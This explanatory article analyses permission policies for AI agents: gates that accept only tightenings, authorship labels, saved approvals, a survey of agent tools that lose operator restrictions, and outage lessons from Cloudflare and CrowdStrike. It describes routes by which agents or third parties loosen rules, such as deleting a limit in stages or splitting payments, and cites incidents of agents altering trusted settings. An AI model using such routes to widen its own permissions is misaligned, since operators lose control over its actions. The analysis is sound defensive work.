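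The theorem means that a designer who allows arbitrary changes to permissions can't rely on a general tool to predict their consequences. A particular system with changeable permissions may still be safe, and engineers can often analyse it. Freezing the rules removes the problem. Another approach is to allow only certain kinds of change. For example, Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, lets users create a role only if they already hold all the permissions in it.

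### The argument for fixed rules

The case for the ban rests on the premise that a check is only as strong as the rules it applies. According to Claude Code's documentation, an answer to a prompt can't override a rule that forbids an action. Fei and colleagues found that this was true of each decision but not of a whole run, because an answer to one prompt could change the rules for the next decision.

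In two of the cases in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, attackers led deployed agents to alter memory or settings that the surrounding system trusted. Agents also changed evaluation settings during the July 2026 break-in described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

This premise strongly supports the first two bans. It is a weaker reason to stop a careful administrator from changing a rule, since the administrator is already part of the trusted computing base.

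Another premise is that tests and proofs apply to only one version of the policy. The proof that Rule 1 never permits a payment to the wrong account doesn't cover an edited Rule 1. But a solver can check a policy this small in well under a second, and the operator could have the filter reject any new version that fails. For properties that a solver can prove, this premise therefore supports a ban on unchecked versions, not on all changes. Tests with real models are slower, and few companies would repeat hundreds of them every time someone adjusted a limit.

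The last premise is that an auditor needs to know which rules applied to each decision. A log that records the policy version with every decision shows this, even if the version changes ten times a day. The auditor may also need to know who made each change. Claude Code stores each rule without its author, so deleting a rule by answering a prompt leaves the same records as the operator's own edit. Better records would fix this without a ban on runtime rule changes.

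These premises make a strong case for the second ban and a more limited one for the third. The third adds protection against hurried or deceived administrators and stolen administrator passwords, provided that a release needs a second person's approval. But it also means the company can't close a gap that a thief has already found without waiting for a release or stopping the agent altogether. The company could reasonably apply the third ban to Rule 1, which should hardly ever change, and let an administrator adjust the amount in Rule 2 up to a fixed ceiling.

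### Does zero trust require dynamic policy?

A reader of NIST's account of zero trust might object that the ban contradicts it. One of NIST's tenets is that dynamic policy should determine access, based on factors such as the current condition of the user's device. Someone writing a rule in January can't know that a laptop will miss a security update in June.

Fixed rules can handle the laptop, though. The policy can contain the rule "Refuse requests from any device without the latest security update" from the start, and the system can update its record of each device every hour. Decisions then change with conditions under the same written rule. Much of what NIST calls dynamic policy is this kind of state change, which is compatible with even the strictest ban if the source of each fact is trustworthy.

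This answer works only when someone has foreseen which facts will matter. If the company gives its agent a new tool for paying by card, default deny will refuse every use of it because no rule mentions it. If thieves start billing for goods that never arrived, the company may want to compare invoices with delivery records. The five rules don't refer to deliveries, so someone has to write a new rule, because updating the records won't help.

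*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises a harder version of the objection. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's job depends on what the user asks and may change during the work. The paper therefore argues that security policies for agents need to be "dynamic and task-specific". This is consistent with the paper's rule that outside content can't widen an agent's permissions, because that rule restricts who can change the policy but not when. Both positions fit the second ban better than the third.

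The company can get some of this flexibility under the third ban by using a fixed outer policy with a narrower policy for each task. Maria could specify that today's run covers only Nordhof's invoices, and the system would record supplier 118 as the only permitted payee. The five rules would still apply, so a mistake in the task policy could never permit a payment they forbid. Websites constantly send browsers new code, and browsers similarly limit what that code can reach.

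This arrangement suits the accounts-payable agent because the outer policy can be tight. A general office assistant may need to email almost anyone and edit or delete almost any file, depending on the request. An outer policy loose enough to allow that prevents little, so most of the protection has to come from the task policy. Whatever writes the new task policy for each request is part of the trusted computing base.

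## Which rule changes keep existing protections

A company that permits some rule changes at runtime must decide which changes the system may accept and from whom. Suppose it hires an outside fraud-screening service to approve or reject payments that the policy leaves open. The service might reasonably add a rule refusing all payments to a suspicious supplier, then remove it once it has cleared the supplier. But if the service can remove rules, it might also remove the €5,000 limit.

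*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates the authority to decide under the current rules from the authority to change them. The screening service needs only the authority to decide. Fei and colleagues work out how much authority over the rules the company could also give the service without losing any of the company's own refusals.

### The denied set

In their model, a policy R is a collection of rules that one or more checks read. One check might be the filter on tool calls, and another might be a sandbox that limits which websites a program can reach. The denied set M(R) contains every action that at least one check refuses, with a note of which check refuses it.

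An update u turns a policy R into a new policy u(R). The update is a tightening if u(R) still refuses everything R refused, meaning M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R), where ⊇ means "contains all of". It is a loosening if u(R) permits anything R refused.

Rules 3 and 4 depend on earlier events, so an action in the accounts-payable policy has to include the recorded state. For example, the denied set contains "pay Adler Logistics €4,100 when the day's total is €18,700", but not the same payment when the total is zero. Some possible updates to this policy are:

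| Update | Effect on the denied set | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit in Rule 2 to €4,000 | Adds payments above €4,000 and up to €5,000 | Tightening |
| Refuse all payments to Adler Logistics | Adds every payment to Adler that the policy allowed | Tightening |
| Raise the limit in Rule 2 to €6,000 | Removes some payments above €5,000 | Loosening |
| Set the limit at €8,000 for Nordhof Paper and €2,000 for everyone else | Adds many payments but removes some large ones to Nordhof | Loosening |
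| Let the agent add suppliers to the register | Removes an action that Rule 5 refused | Loosening |

The operator writes the starting policy R₀. Other parties then send updates, and a program called the gate accepts or refuses each one, producing the later policies R₁, R₂ and so on. The gate is safe if the system never permits an action in M(R₀), whatever updates the parties send.

If an update raises the payment limit to €50,000, the filter will allow a €40,000 payment that it previously refused. It is following its current rules, but the operator has lost a protection. Claude Code, a deployed product, has this weakness.

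### Updates without a record of authors

Many systems store rules without recording who wrote them. Fei and colleagues prove that a gate in such a system is safe if and only if every update u it accepts at policy R satisfies M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R).

*Proof.* If the gate accepts only tightenings, then M(R₀) ⊆ M(R₁) ⊆ M(R₂) and so on, so every original refusal survives. Now suppose the gate accepts a loosening at some policy R. The operator could have written exactly that policy as the starting one. The gate would then have the same information and accept the same update, which would permit something the operator had refused. ∎

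A gate that can't read the current rules has to be stricter still, accepting only updates that would not loosen any possible policy. It must reject "set the limit to €4,000", because that tightens a limit of €5,000 but loosens one of €3,000. It can accept "set the limit to €4,000 or the current limit, whichever is lower".

The theorem implies that if the screening service adds a denial for Adler on Monday and clears Adler on Wednesday, the gate must still block the rule's deletion. The gate cannot distinguish the service's rule from an identical one that the operator might have written.

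### When a second check reads the same list

Adding an "allow" rule in Claude Code can widen its sandbox even if every denial stays in place, because the sandbox uses some allow rules as a list of the places that commands may reach. The new rule doesn't reduce what Claude Code's permission check refuses. In that check, a denial always overrides an allow rule, and an action that no rule covers leads to a prompt instead of a refusal.

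The same thing could happen at the company. Suppose the program that opens PDF invoices runs in a sandbox that lets it contact only the domains allowed by the company's email rules. Someone adds a rule allowing email to nordhof.example. Rule 4 still blocks that email once the agent has opened a bank file, so the email check still blocks everything it did before. But the PDF program can now send data to Nordhof's website.

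Allow rules are risky even without a sandbox, because under Rule 5 any allow rule that has an effect loosens existing protections. So the company should never accept one from the screening service.

Fei and colleagues compared several gates in 20,000 random simulated runs. A gate that blocked only harmful changes to deny rules lost one of the operator's sandbox restrictions in more than a third of the runs. Claude Code's existing behaviour lost a restriction in more than half. The four gates that followed the theorems and took every check into account lost none.

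### Why a deletion can be hard to check

Deleting a denial is harmless if the remaining denials block everything it blocked. This is easy to check if one remaining rule covers all of it, but sometimes it takes several rules together. Suppose the company has one rule against payments at weekends, another against payments on Saturdays and a third against payments on Sundays. Deleting the weekend rule changes nothing, although neither of the other rules could replace it alone.

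The number of cases grows quickly as rules combine more conditions. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a payment, such as whether it is urgent or goes abroad, give 2^30 combinations, or about a billion, and a set of narrow rules might cover all but one of them.

Fei and colleagues prove that checking exactly whether a deletion is harmless is coNP-hard if the rules mix different kinds of wildcard, such as one that matches any single character and one that matches any string of characters. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of rules, so that a certain deletion is harmless exactly when the formula is true in every case. A fast way to check all deletions would therefore also be a fast way to test whether such formulas are always true, and nobody knows one. The check is quick if all the patterns use the same kind of wildcard.

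A gate can avoid the difficulty by accepting a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. It then rejects some harmless deletions, such as removing the weekend rule, but never accepts a harmful one. The accounts-payable policy, however, is small enough to check exactly.

### What a record of authors adds

If every rule carries a label naming its author, the gate can be more generous. Let R_c be the rules written by party c, and let u(R)_c be that party's rules after the update. The gate accepts an update from party e if and only if

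M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than e.

Fei and colleagues prove that each party can then lift its own refusals but no one else's, as long as any rule author's denial always takes precedence. One party's update can't shrink what another party's rules refuse. The operator doesn't send updates through this gate, so all of its refusals remain in force.

The screening service can now delete its own denial for Adler on Wednesday. If the operator had also refused payments to Adler, those payments would stay blocked.

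The gate has to examine each author's rules separately. If it only checked that an update never releases an action that someone else's rules currently refuse, the service could remove the operator's €5,000 limit in stages. The service would first add its own copy of the limit, then delete the operator's original. That deletion would release nothing, because the copy would still refuse large payments. The service could then delete the copy as its own rule. Under the theorem, the gate refuses to delete the original, because the operator's rules on their own would refuse less.

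The labels also have to distinguish all the parties that need protection from one another. If every outside party shares one label, the operator is still protected, but a carelessly written plugin could delete the denials that a security plugin added.

A simpler gate compares only the labels and accepts an update if every rule the update deletes or replaces carries the sender's label. The gate then avoids the hard problem of deciding whether the remaining rules make up for a deleted one. Labels also let a system remove a plugin's rules without deleting others. Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, labels the rules that each extension adds and deletes exactly those when the extension stops. Without labels, the clean-up might delete an identical rule that the operator wrote.

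Labels don't make new allow rules safe under Rule 5. An allow rule from the screening service would release an action for everybody, no matter who wrote the other rules. The company can let the service add and remove only its own denials.

### Saved approvals

An "always allow" button may create a broader rule than the person who clicked it intended. Suppose the policy sends payments above €1,000 to a manager for approval unless a denial already blocks them. The manager clicks "always allow" for a €2,000 payment to Adler, and the system saves the rule "Allow payments to Adler". The ranking of that rule against Rule 2 determines whether Adler can now receive €7,000.

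In Fei and colleagues' theorem about saved approvals, the highest-ranked matching rule decides, and a denial wins a tie. Let D be the set of ranks that the operator's denials have, π_k the rank of the k-th saved approval, and g(c) the set of requests that the system allows after someone approves request c. Saving approvals is safe for every operator policy with those ranks if and only if one of these conditions holds:

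- π_k ≤ min D for every k, so no saved approval ranks above any denial.
- g(c) = {c} for every c, so each approval covers only the exact request.

An approval that ranks no higher than any denial can't override one. An approval for one exact request is also safe, because the system asks for approval only when it doesn't already refuse the request. A broader approval that outranks a denial can allow requests that the denial forbids.

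If denials always take precedence, as in deny-overrides, the first condition holds automatically and Rule 2 blocks the €7,000 payment. If the latest matching rule takes precedence, the payment goes through because the saved approval comes after Rule 2.

Saving the exact request is hard for this company because an approval such as "Allow €2,000 to Adler" specifies the amount and the supplier but omits the day's total. If that approval outranks Rule 3, the agent can make the payment even after spending the day's €20,000. An exact approval would have to include the recorded state, which would make it nearly useless as a standing permission. Ranking saved approvals below every denial is therefore the better choice.

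In simulations with 5,000 runs for each method, broad saved approvals caused the operator to lose a restriction in 2,567 runs when the last matching rule won and in 2,591 when numeric priorities decided. The operator lost none when denials always won. Saving only the exact request, or ranking approvals low, prevented every loss under all three methods.

### Thirteen designs in ten systems

Fei and colleagues then used the theorems to predict whether real systems keep the operator's restrictions. They needed three facts about each design: what another party can change, how each check combines matching rules, and whether the system records authors. The predictions matched the outcome for all thirteen designs they examined, across ten agent systems:

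| What another party can do | Designs that kept the restrictions | Designs that lost them |
|---|---|---|
| Send changes to the rules | Claude Code's managed rules, Claude Code's session-only mode, Gemini CLI's extensions, Progent | Claude Code's default answers, Goose, Copilot SDK |
| Save approvals as rules | VS Code's Copilot agent, Codex (permission check) | opencode, Gemini CLI's saved answers, Codex (sandbox) |
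| Replace the procedure that decides | None | DeepSeek Harness, Koishi |

Five designs kept the operator's restrictions and seven did not. One of the five, Claude Code's session-only mode, exists in the software but isn't in use. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, kept the restrictions in its permission check but not in its sandbox, because some saved approvals also let a command run outside the sandbox. Progent accepts a narrower policy automatically only after a solver has confirmed that it is narrower.

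Gemini CLI gives saved approvals priority 950, so the theorem predicts that they override an operator's denial only if its priority is below 950. In tests at eight priorities, the denial failed at every tested value up to 949 and held at 950, 951 and 999.

Thirteen correct predictions are good evidence that the theorems apply to real software, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it first appears. The researchers ran only nine of the designs and checked the other four against their source code or a model of their policies. They recorded only five of the predictions before running the system. The seven failures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers selected designs in which another party could affect later decisions. The developers of opencode describe its permission system as a usability feature and not a security boundary, and their development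 version now saves approvals safely.

The proposed fix to Claude Code would affect only two of the 253 marketplace plugins that can answer a permission prompt. These are the only two that send rule updates, and both would keep working.

### A fixed upper layer

An operator may want an administrator to loosen everyday rules without putting the most important limits at risk. Wu and colleagues divide the policy into a root policy K and an operational policy P, which holds the everyday rules. The system permits an action only if both layers do, so

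Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅),

where Allow is the set of permitted actions and ∅ is an empty everyday policy that adds no restrictions. Wu and colleagues call this root-policy dominance. It holds because any action that passes both layers must pass the root layer.

The company could put Rule 1 and the €5,000 limit in the root policy, and set an everyday limit of €3,000. An administrator could raise the everyday limit to €4,500 during a busy week. This loosens the policy as a whole, but everything the root policy blocks stays blocked. The company should therefore use the €5,000 limit to calculate its possible losses, even though the everyday limit is usually lower.

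Dominance fails if the everyday policy can change what the root policy means. Suppose the root requires an approved purchase order for every payment, but the everyday policy defines "approved". An administrator could then define every order as approved, and the requirement would have no effect. Wu and colleagues therefore let the everyday policy add evidence requirements but not remove or reinterpret the root's.

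They also distinguish adding a condition, which can only reduce what the system permits, from replacing the whole policy with a new version. A new version may permit more than the old one even if it contains more rules, so the system has to compare what the two versions permit. In their design, any change of version, even one that only tightens the rules, cancels unused approvals, and the agent must request them again.

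*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar structure for agents that gain new memories and tools over time. The user sets a fixed ceiling B, a set of permitted effects. If the system proposes to make a set of effects P available, the agent receives only P ∩ B, the effects in P that B also contains. The agent's authority can shrink freely and can grow within the ceiling when specified evidence conditions are met, but only a new grant from the user can replace the ceiling.

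For example, a new accounts-payable agent might start with a €1,000 limit and earn a €5,000 limit after a month of correct payments. This could reduce losses from ordinary mistakes, but it gives less protection against a malicious agent, which could pay correctly for a month to get the higher limit. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that when an agent can produce the evidence itself, the only security guarantee is the ceiling.

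### The cost of accepting only tightenings

A gate that accepts only tightenings can work well in practice. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for a smart home, where a policy sets the conditions under which an agent may unlock a door. The gate accepts a new policy only if each old condition follows from a new one. For example, it allows the maximum age of a sensor reading to fall from 30 seconds to 15, because any reading that meets the new limit also meets the old one. Language models wrote 12 tightenings and 12 loosenings on request. The gate accepted all the tightenings and refused all the loosenings, taking less than 20 microseconds for each.

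The gate preserves the original policy's refusals, but it can't supply conditions that nobody wrote. When Zhan and colleagues left out the two conditions about whether a resident was at home, the filter admitted 24 of 60 requests that the full policy would have refused. Adding those conditions would count as a tightening, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

Mistaken refusals are harder to repair, because they accumulate. Suppose the company has 64 suppliers, and each week the screening service wrongly blocks one that it hasn't blocked before. If the gate accepts only changes that tighten its rules, the agent can pay just 12 suppliers after a year. The gate remains safe in the formal sense throughout, as it would even if an attacker took over the service and blocked every supplier on the first day.

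Strict policies have drawbacks even when nobody makes a mistake. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and administrator privileges. Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited.

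These figures compare fixed policies, so they don't measure how refusals accumulate over time. The agents also discovered each restriction only when an action failed. Telling them the rules in advance might have prevented some wasted attempts, but the seven impossible tasks would still have failed.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) defend automatic controls that can only tighten. They argue that a wrongful refusal does harm but can be reversed, since a person can review it, while the harm from a wrongful permission may be permanent. They acknowledge that such a control depends on people to correct its excessive restrictions, but report no measurements of how often this happens.

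The asymmetry holds for most payments but not all. If the agent can't pay the heating firm by Friday, the pipes may freeze over the weekend.

Giving each new refusal an expiry date can limit the damage. For example, the screening service could add the rule "Refuse payments to Adler until Friday". Adding this rule tightens the restrictions, and its expiry on Friday isn't an update, because the rule never covered later payments. The gate can therefore accept the rule without a record of who wrote it, as long as the service can't alter the clock. Authorship labels would let the service lift the refusal before Friday.

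Neither method helps if the operator's own rule is wrong, so someone must have the authority to loosen it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires two signatures before a rule is loosened, but lets one authorised person tighten a rule immediately and notify others afterwards. The organisation tracks how the tightening affects availability. This suits the accounts-payable agent, as long as people can't sign off on loosening a rule through anything the agent or the screening service controls.

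## Why fixed rules go out of date and how they are updated

Rule 2 of the accounts-payable policy has had a gap from the start, because the agent can get around the €5,000 limit by paying a €7,000 invoice in two instalments. To close the gap, the company has to change the policy, which means releasing a new version if it has banned runtime changes. It could release that version within minutes or spend several days checking it first. Security companies have faced the same choice for years, because they change their products' rules almost daily, and some have published detailed accounts of what happened when they hurried.

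### What makes a policy go out of date

An agent's rules need updating when the agent changes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. It reports that such agents frequently get new prompts, tools and data sources, so someone has to keep revising the description of what each agent may do. Until someone adds a new tool to that description, default deny blocks it. Other refusals, such as when Rule 4 blocks harmless emails, are wrong from the start.

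Replacing the model doesn't change what the filter permits, but the new model may use more of what is permitted. The gap in Rule 2 does little harm while the agent pays every invoice in a single payment. A newer model that is better at getting invoices paid might discover that it can pay in instalments. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026), a study of upgrades to robots' skills, gives a similar example. A new version of a grasping skill uses 40% more force and skips an optional alignment check. Every action stays within the robot's limits, so the runtime checks pass. But the robot behaves abnormally more often, and its recovery procedure stops working properly because it relied on the alignment check.

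New attacks are the most urgent reason to change a rule. On 9 December 2021, a flaw became public in Log4j, a widely used logging program. Anyone who could get a certain string of text into the log could run their own code on the machine. *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* (Graham-Cumming and Martinho, of Cloudflare) reports that the first attempt to exploit it came nine minutes after the flaw became public. Cloudflare carries web traffic for other websites and runs a firewall that checks each request before it reaches the site. *CVE-2021-44228* (Gabor and Bluehs) describes three new firewall rules that looked for the string in different parts of a request. The firewall blocked an average of 5,483 such requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute two days later, for a total of about 74 million over the first three days.

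Many of the targets probably didn't use Log4j, so a blocked request doesn't necessarily mean a prevented break-in. Attackers soon learned to disguise the string with Log4j's own functions, for example by having Log4j convert letters to lower case one at a time, so the rules had to change again. Graham-Cumming and Martinho still told customers to repair Log4j. The rules gave customers time to do so, but a three-day review would have used up most of that time.

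The argument for updating rules quickly is weaker for the accounts-payable filter. Cloudflare's firewall allows anything that no rule forbids, so a new attack works until someone writes a rule against it. A default-deny policy blocks anything that no rule permits, so when it goes out of date, it tends to refuse new things that are harmless. Rule 1, for example, stops a payment to a thief's account however the thief words the invoice. A default-deny policy needs urgent repair only where it already permits something harmful, as Rule 2 does.

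### When haste caused the damage

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company sends out new detection rules as data files. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed more than eight million devices, although it was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

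CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A definition file specified 21 pieces of information about an event for each rule of a certain type, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read it. A rule in the new file needed that value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. An automatic validator relied on the same mistaken definition, so it had passed the file. CrowdStrike now tests each new rule inside the program that will run it, releases it to gradually larger groups of machines, and lets customers decide when to receive it.

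Cloudflare had its own failure in July 2019, even though its staff had followed the procedure. Graham-Cumming (2019) recounts in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that a new firewall rule had a colleague's approval and passed the automatic tests, then reached every server within seconds. The rule contained a badly written text pattern. A simplified part of the pattern takes 23 steps to check the text "x=x" and 555 steps when twenty x's follow the equals sign, and the number of steps keeps growing faster than the length of the text. The servers ran out of computing power, and much of Cloudflare's service was down for 27 minutes. The tests had checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests, but not how much computing power it used.

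The new rule was also in "simulate" mode, so it couldn't block anything, but the servers still had to run it. Undoing the change was slow. The rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall, and engineers struggled to log in to their control panel because the login system depended on the failed network. They eventually switched the whole firewall off, and customers went without it for another 45 minutes.

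In November 2025, a change to database permissions caused an outage at Cloudflare (Cloudflare, 2025). The change doubled the size of a data file for detecting bots, which a program rebuilt every five minutes. The file then exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that carries customers' traffic. Some servers ran older software that didn't crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many real people. Most traffic took about three hours to recover. A ban on rule changes would not have prevented the outage, because nobody edited a rule and the change was to what filter designs call the recorded state.

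Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers released the main change gradually, but it didn't work with an internal testing tool. They turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server in seconds, and this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The December outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

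In all these cases the change counted as data or configuration, so it went through fewer stages than new software would have. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to treat both kinds of change alike. Cloudflare (2026) reported that by May 2026 most of its internal configuration changes went out gradually, with automatic health checks and automatic reversal.

People notice an outage, but a hurried change that permits too much sets off no alarm, and the company may not discover it until a thief exploits it. A good update procedure has to include checks for both problems.

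### A controlled update, step by step

Suppose an employee wants to close the instalment gap by replacing Rule 2 with "Pay at most €5,000 on one invoice". A careful release would go like this:

1. The employee writes down the new rule, the reason for it and the decisions it should change. Here, the filter should start to refuse a second instalment that takes an invoice above €5,000, and nothing else should change.
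2. A second person reviews the proposal and can reject it.
3. A program looks for conflicts with other rules. An exception that allowed €6,000 for rent, for instance, would do nothing if another rule still refused all payments above €5,000.
4. A solver compares what the old and new versions permit.
5. Engineers run the new version on logged requests and examine every decision that differs.
6. The new version runs alongside the old one on live requests, without affecting them. This is a shadow run.
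7. The company applies the new version to a small part of the work.
8. If nothing goes wrong, the company applies it to everything.
9. Engineers keep the earlier version ready in case they have to return to it.

The solver's comparison is called change-impact analysis. It searches for a request r and a recorded state s that satisfy either of these formulas:

- newly permitted: Allow_new(r, s) ∧ ¬Allow_old(r, s)
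- newly refused: Allow_old(r, s) ∧ ¬Allow_new(r, s)

For this proposal, the solver would find a €9,000 payment without an invoice number to a registered supplier. The old rule blocked this payment, but the new one allows it because its limit applies only to payments on an invoice. A reviewer could easily miss this because the new wording looks stricter. The employee can fix it by keeping the old limit alongside the new one and requiring an invoice number for every payment. The solver then finds no payment that the new rules allow and the old rule blocked.

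The solver can find every kind of difference, and replaying the log helps show which ones will matter in practice, which the solver can't do. Suppose the log holds 400 payments from last month, and the corrected version changes six decisions. Two are for second instalments on large invoices, as intended. The other four are for rent, because the landlord doesn't send invoices. The company can now write an exception for rent before any rent payment is late. Replaying works only if the log contains the facts the new rule needs. If the old filter never recorded invoice numbers, engineers have to collect that data first.

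In a shadow run, Pal and colleagues treat a disagreement between the two versions as a reason to investigate, not as proof that either is wrong. Disagreements are harder to interpret when a rule keeps a daily total. If the new version would have refused a €4,000 payment that the old one allowed, the total still includes that €4,000, so the new version will look too strict for the rest of the day. Cloudflare found in 2019 that a rule that can't block anything can still use up a machine's processing time, so the shadow version should run as a separate program with its own limits on time and memory.

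During a limited release, the old and new versions must share one record of the daily total. If each keeps its own, the agent can pay €20,000 under each. If the new version repairs a gap, that gap stays open for invoices that still go through the old version, and a thief may be able to tell which ones those are.

### Signatures and version numbers

The filter usually checks a digital signature to confirm that a new policy comes from the company. Whoever approves the release uses a secret key to compute a code from the policy file. The filter checks this code with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce new codes. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the check fails. The company can require signatures from two people, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge an approval. A signature confirms who approved a policy, but a genuine file can still be faulty, like the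 one from CrowdStrike that crashed eight million devices.

Old policies also keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who can deliver files to the filter could resend last year's policy, with its limit of €10,000. To prevent this, the filter stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. The same check would block a legitimate rollback, so if version 8 fails, the company has to reissue the text of version 7 as version 9. An attacker might still stop a new policy from arriving. An expiry date in each policy limits how long the filter can keep using the old one, but if the company forgets to renew the policy, the filter will refuse everything.

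*Secure Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) builds such checks into a mathematical model of a training environment in which "teachers" guide a developing AI system. The policy that teachers can change contains only a few numbers, but the update logic would suit other systems too. An update succeeds only if it comes from a teacher, its values lie within fixed limits and its version number is exactly one higher than the current one. The evidence about the teacher's identity and the update's source must be confirmed, and the update fails if it is refuted, missing or contradictory.

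The researchers proved six security properties of the model and then checked a program that implements it. Within small limits, such as at most four policy versions, the check covered 6,262 states and 72,329,329 transitions and found no violation. They also planted faults to test the search, which detected a version of the program that left a permit active after an update.

It also exposed a problem that the six properties didn't cover. In 21,708 transitions, the program allowed a tool call or data export from an unconfirmed source, such as an injected web page. Secure updates to the policy don't prevent this if the policy doesn't check where an action came from. One extra line of code fixed the problem. The model leaves out cryptography and availability, and it depends on other software to report identities correctly. It also lets one contradictory report block an update, so anyone who can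 submit evidence can delay a repair.

### Tasks already under way

An update may arrive when the agent has paid one instalment and is about to propose the next. In Drechsler and Plump's model, every update cancels the open permit, and the system checks each action again when it takes effect. Each action must also name the current policy version, so an action prepared under the old version fails. Wu and colleagues' execution grants lapse in a similar way. Applying the new rules mid-task is the right choice when they close a gap, because an attacker could otherwise start a long task before the update and finish it under the old rules.

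Updating the filter's rules in the middle of a task can leave work half done. If the agent has paid a supplier and the new rules block the email about the payment, someone has to send that email by hand. A change that isn't urgent can wait until the agent finishes the current invoice.

A new rule that depends on past events also needs a record of them. If the filter starts adding up payments per invoice on the day of the release, it will show a total of zero for an invoice on which the agent paid €3,500 the day before, and the agent can then pay the other €3,500. The company has to fill in the totals from its payment log before the rule takes effect.

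### How well staged updates work

Uber's filter uses a language model to compare users' messages and the agent's replies with lists of what is allowed and forbidden, so it isn't deterministic. It also doesn't check tool calls. But the update procedure that Pal and colleagues describe would work for a deterministic filter too. To change a list, engineers copy it, edit the copy and freeze the result as a snapshot. They never edit a list that is in use. The snapshot first has to pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, and it then stays the same through the shadow run, limited release and full release. Engineers keep the examples that prompted a change out of the tests that judge it, and a person must approve every activation. If a release goes wrong, the previous snapshot stays in force or is restored.

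In one experiment, a single revision of the allowed list cut the share of messages that the filter wrongly approved from 9.9% to 4.7%, while wrongful blocks stayed just under 4%. Pal and colleagues made the revision after studying errors on the same benchmark, which can make the gain look larger than it is, though they also checked it on examples they had held back. Adding a list of forbidden requests cut wrongful approvals to 2.0% but raised wrongful blocks to 8.2%. Both results measure the quality of the lists and don't show how many faulty updates the procedure catches.

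Qin and colleagues measured the stages using a simulated robot arm. Their system upgrades skills, not filter rules, but it checks whether the existing policy still covers what a new version can do, which also matters for filters. It also checks whether the rest of the system can still call the new skill, whether the skill behaves as expected and whether the robot can recover from a failure. Versions that pass go on to isolated tests, a shadow run, monitored activation and, if necessary, rollback.

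| After six rounds of upgrades | No upgrades | Immediate replacement | Staged upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The staged process avoided every unsafe activation, but it kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task success. That fraction is uncertain because results varied widely across the 15 runs and the difference in success between staged and immediate upgrades wasn't statistically significant.

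In a separate test, the compatibility checks stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty candidates. Shadow runs accounted for 40% of the regressions found in testing, so isolated tests alone would have missed many. Rollback worked only about 80% of the time. Restoring a policy file should be easier than restoring a robot's skill, but an operator still shouldn't approve a doubtful change on the assumption that it can always be undone. The researchers designed the faults themselves, and real upgrades may fail in ways the checks don't cover.

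### What a delay costs

Suppose thieves exploit a gap in the policy 0.2 times a day on average, at a cost of €10,000 each time. If staging delays the release that closes the gap by three days, the expected cost of the delay is 0.2 × 3 × €10,000 = €6,000. Suppose a faulty release would cost €500,000, and staging cuts the chance of one from 2% to 0.2%. Staging then saves an expected 1.8% of €500,000, or €9,000, which is more than the delay costs.

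In general, if λ is the number of attacks a day, d the delay in days, L the loss from each attack, F the cost of a failed release, and p₀ and p₁ the chances of failure without and with staging, the delay is worthwhile when

λ × d × L < (p₀ − p₁) × F

At 0.5 attacks a day, the delay costs €15,000 and the answer reverses. The two sides are equal at 0.3 attacks a day.

The attack rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it can change quickly. Blocked Log4j requests rose fivefold in two days, so a rate measured before a gap becomes public will be far too low afterwards. The 2% chance of failure is an assumption, and it would be much too high for Cloudflare. Graham-Cumming reports 476 requests to change firewall rules in 60 days. At 2% each, about ten of them would have caused a serious failure, yet the July 2019 outage was the company's first global one in six years. A lower chance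 of failure favours faster updates, but a failure at Cloudflare costs far more than €500,000.

The company could also stage the release for one day. Most bad releases probably fail early, so suppose one day of staging cuts the chance of failure to 0.5%. That saves €7,500. Even at 0.5 attacks a day, the one-day delay costs only €5,000, so a one-day staged release is better than staging for three days or not at all.

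### Emergency refusals

The company can avoid much of this trade-off by refusing the dangerous action at once and taking three days over the permanent rule. If clerks pay the affected suppliers by hand while the agent is blocked from doing so, at perhaps €300 a day, the wait costs €900 instead of €15,000. An emergency refusal tightens the rules, so it can safely skip most of the procedure.

Emergency mechanisms put availability at risk. A mistaken employee, or an attacker with an employee's password, could use one to stop the company from paying anyone. The mechanisms can also have faults that nobody has found. Cloudflare had used its off switch several times before December 2025, when its engineers followed the written procedure but used the switch on a type of rule it had never been used on before.

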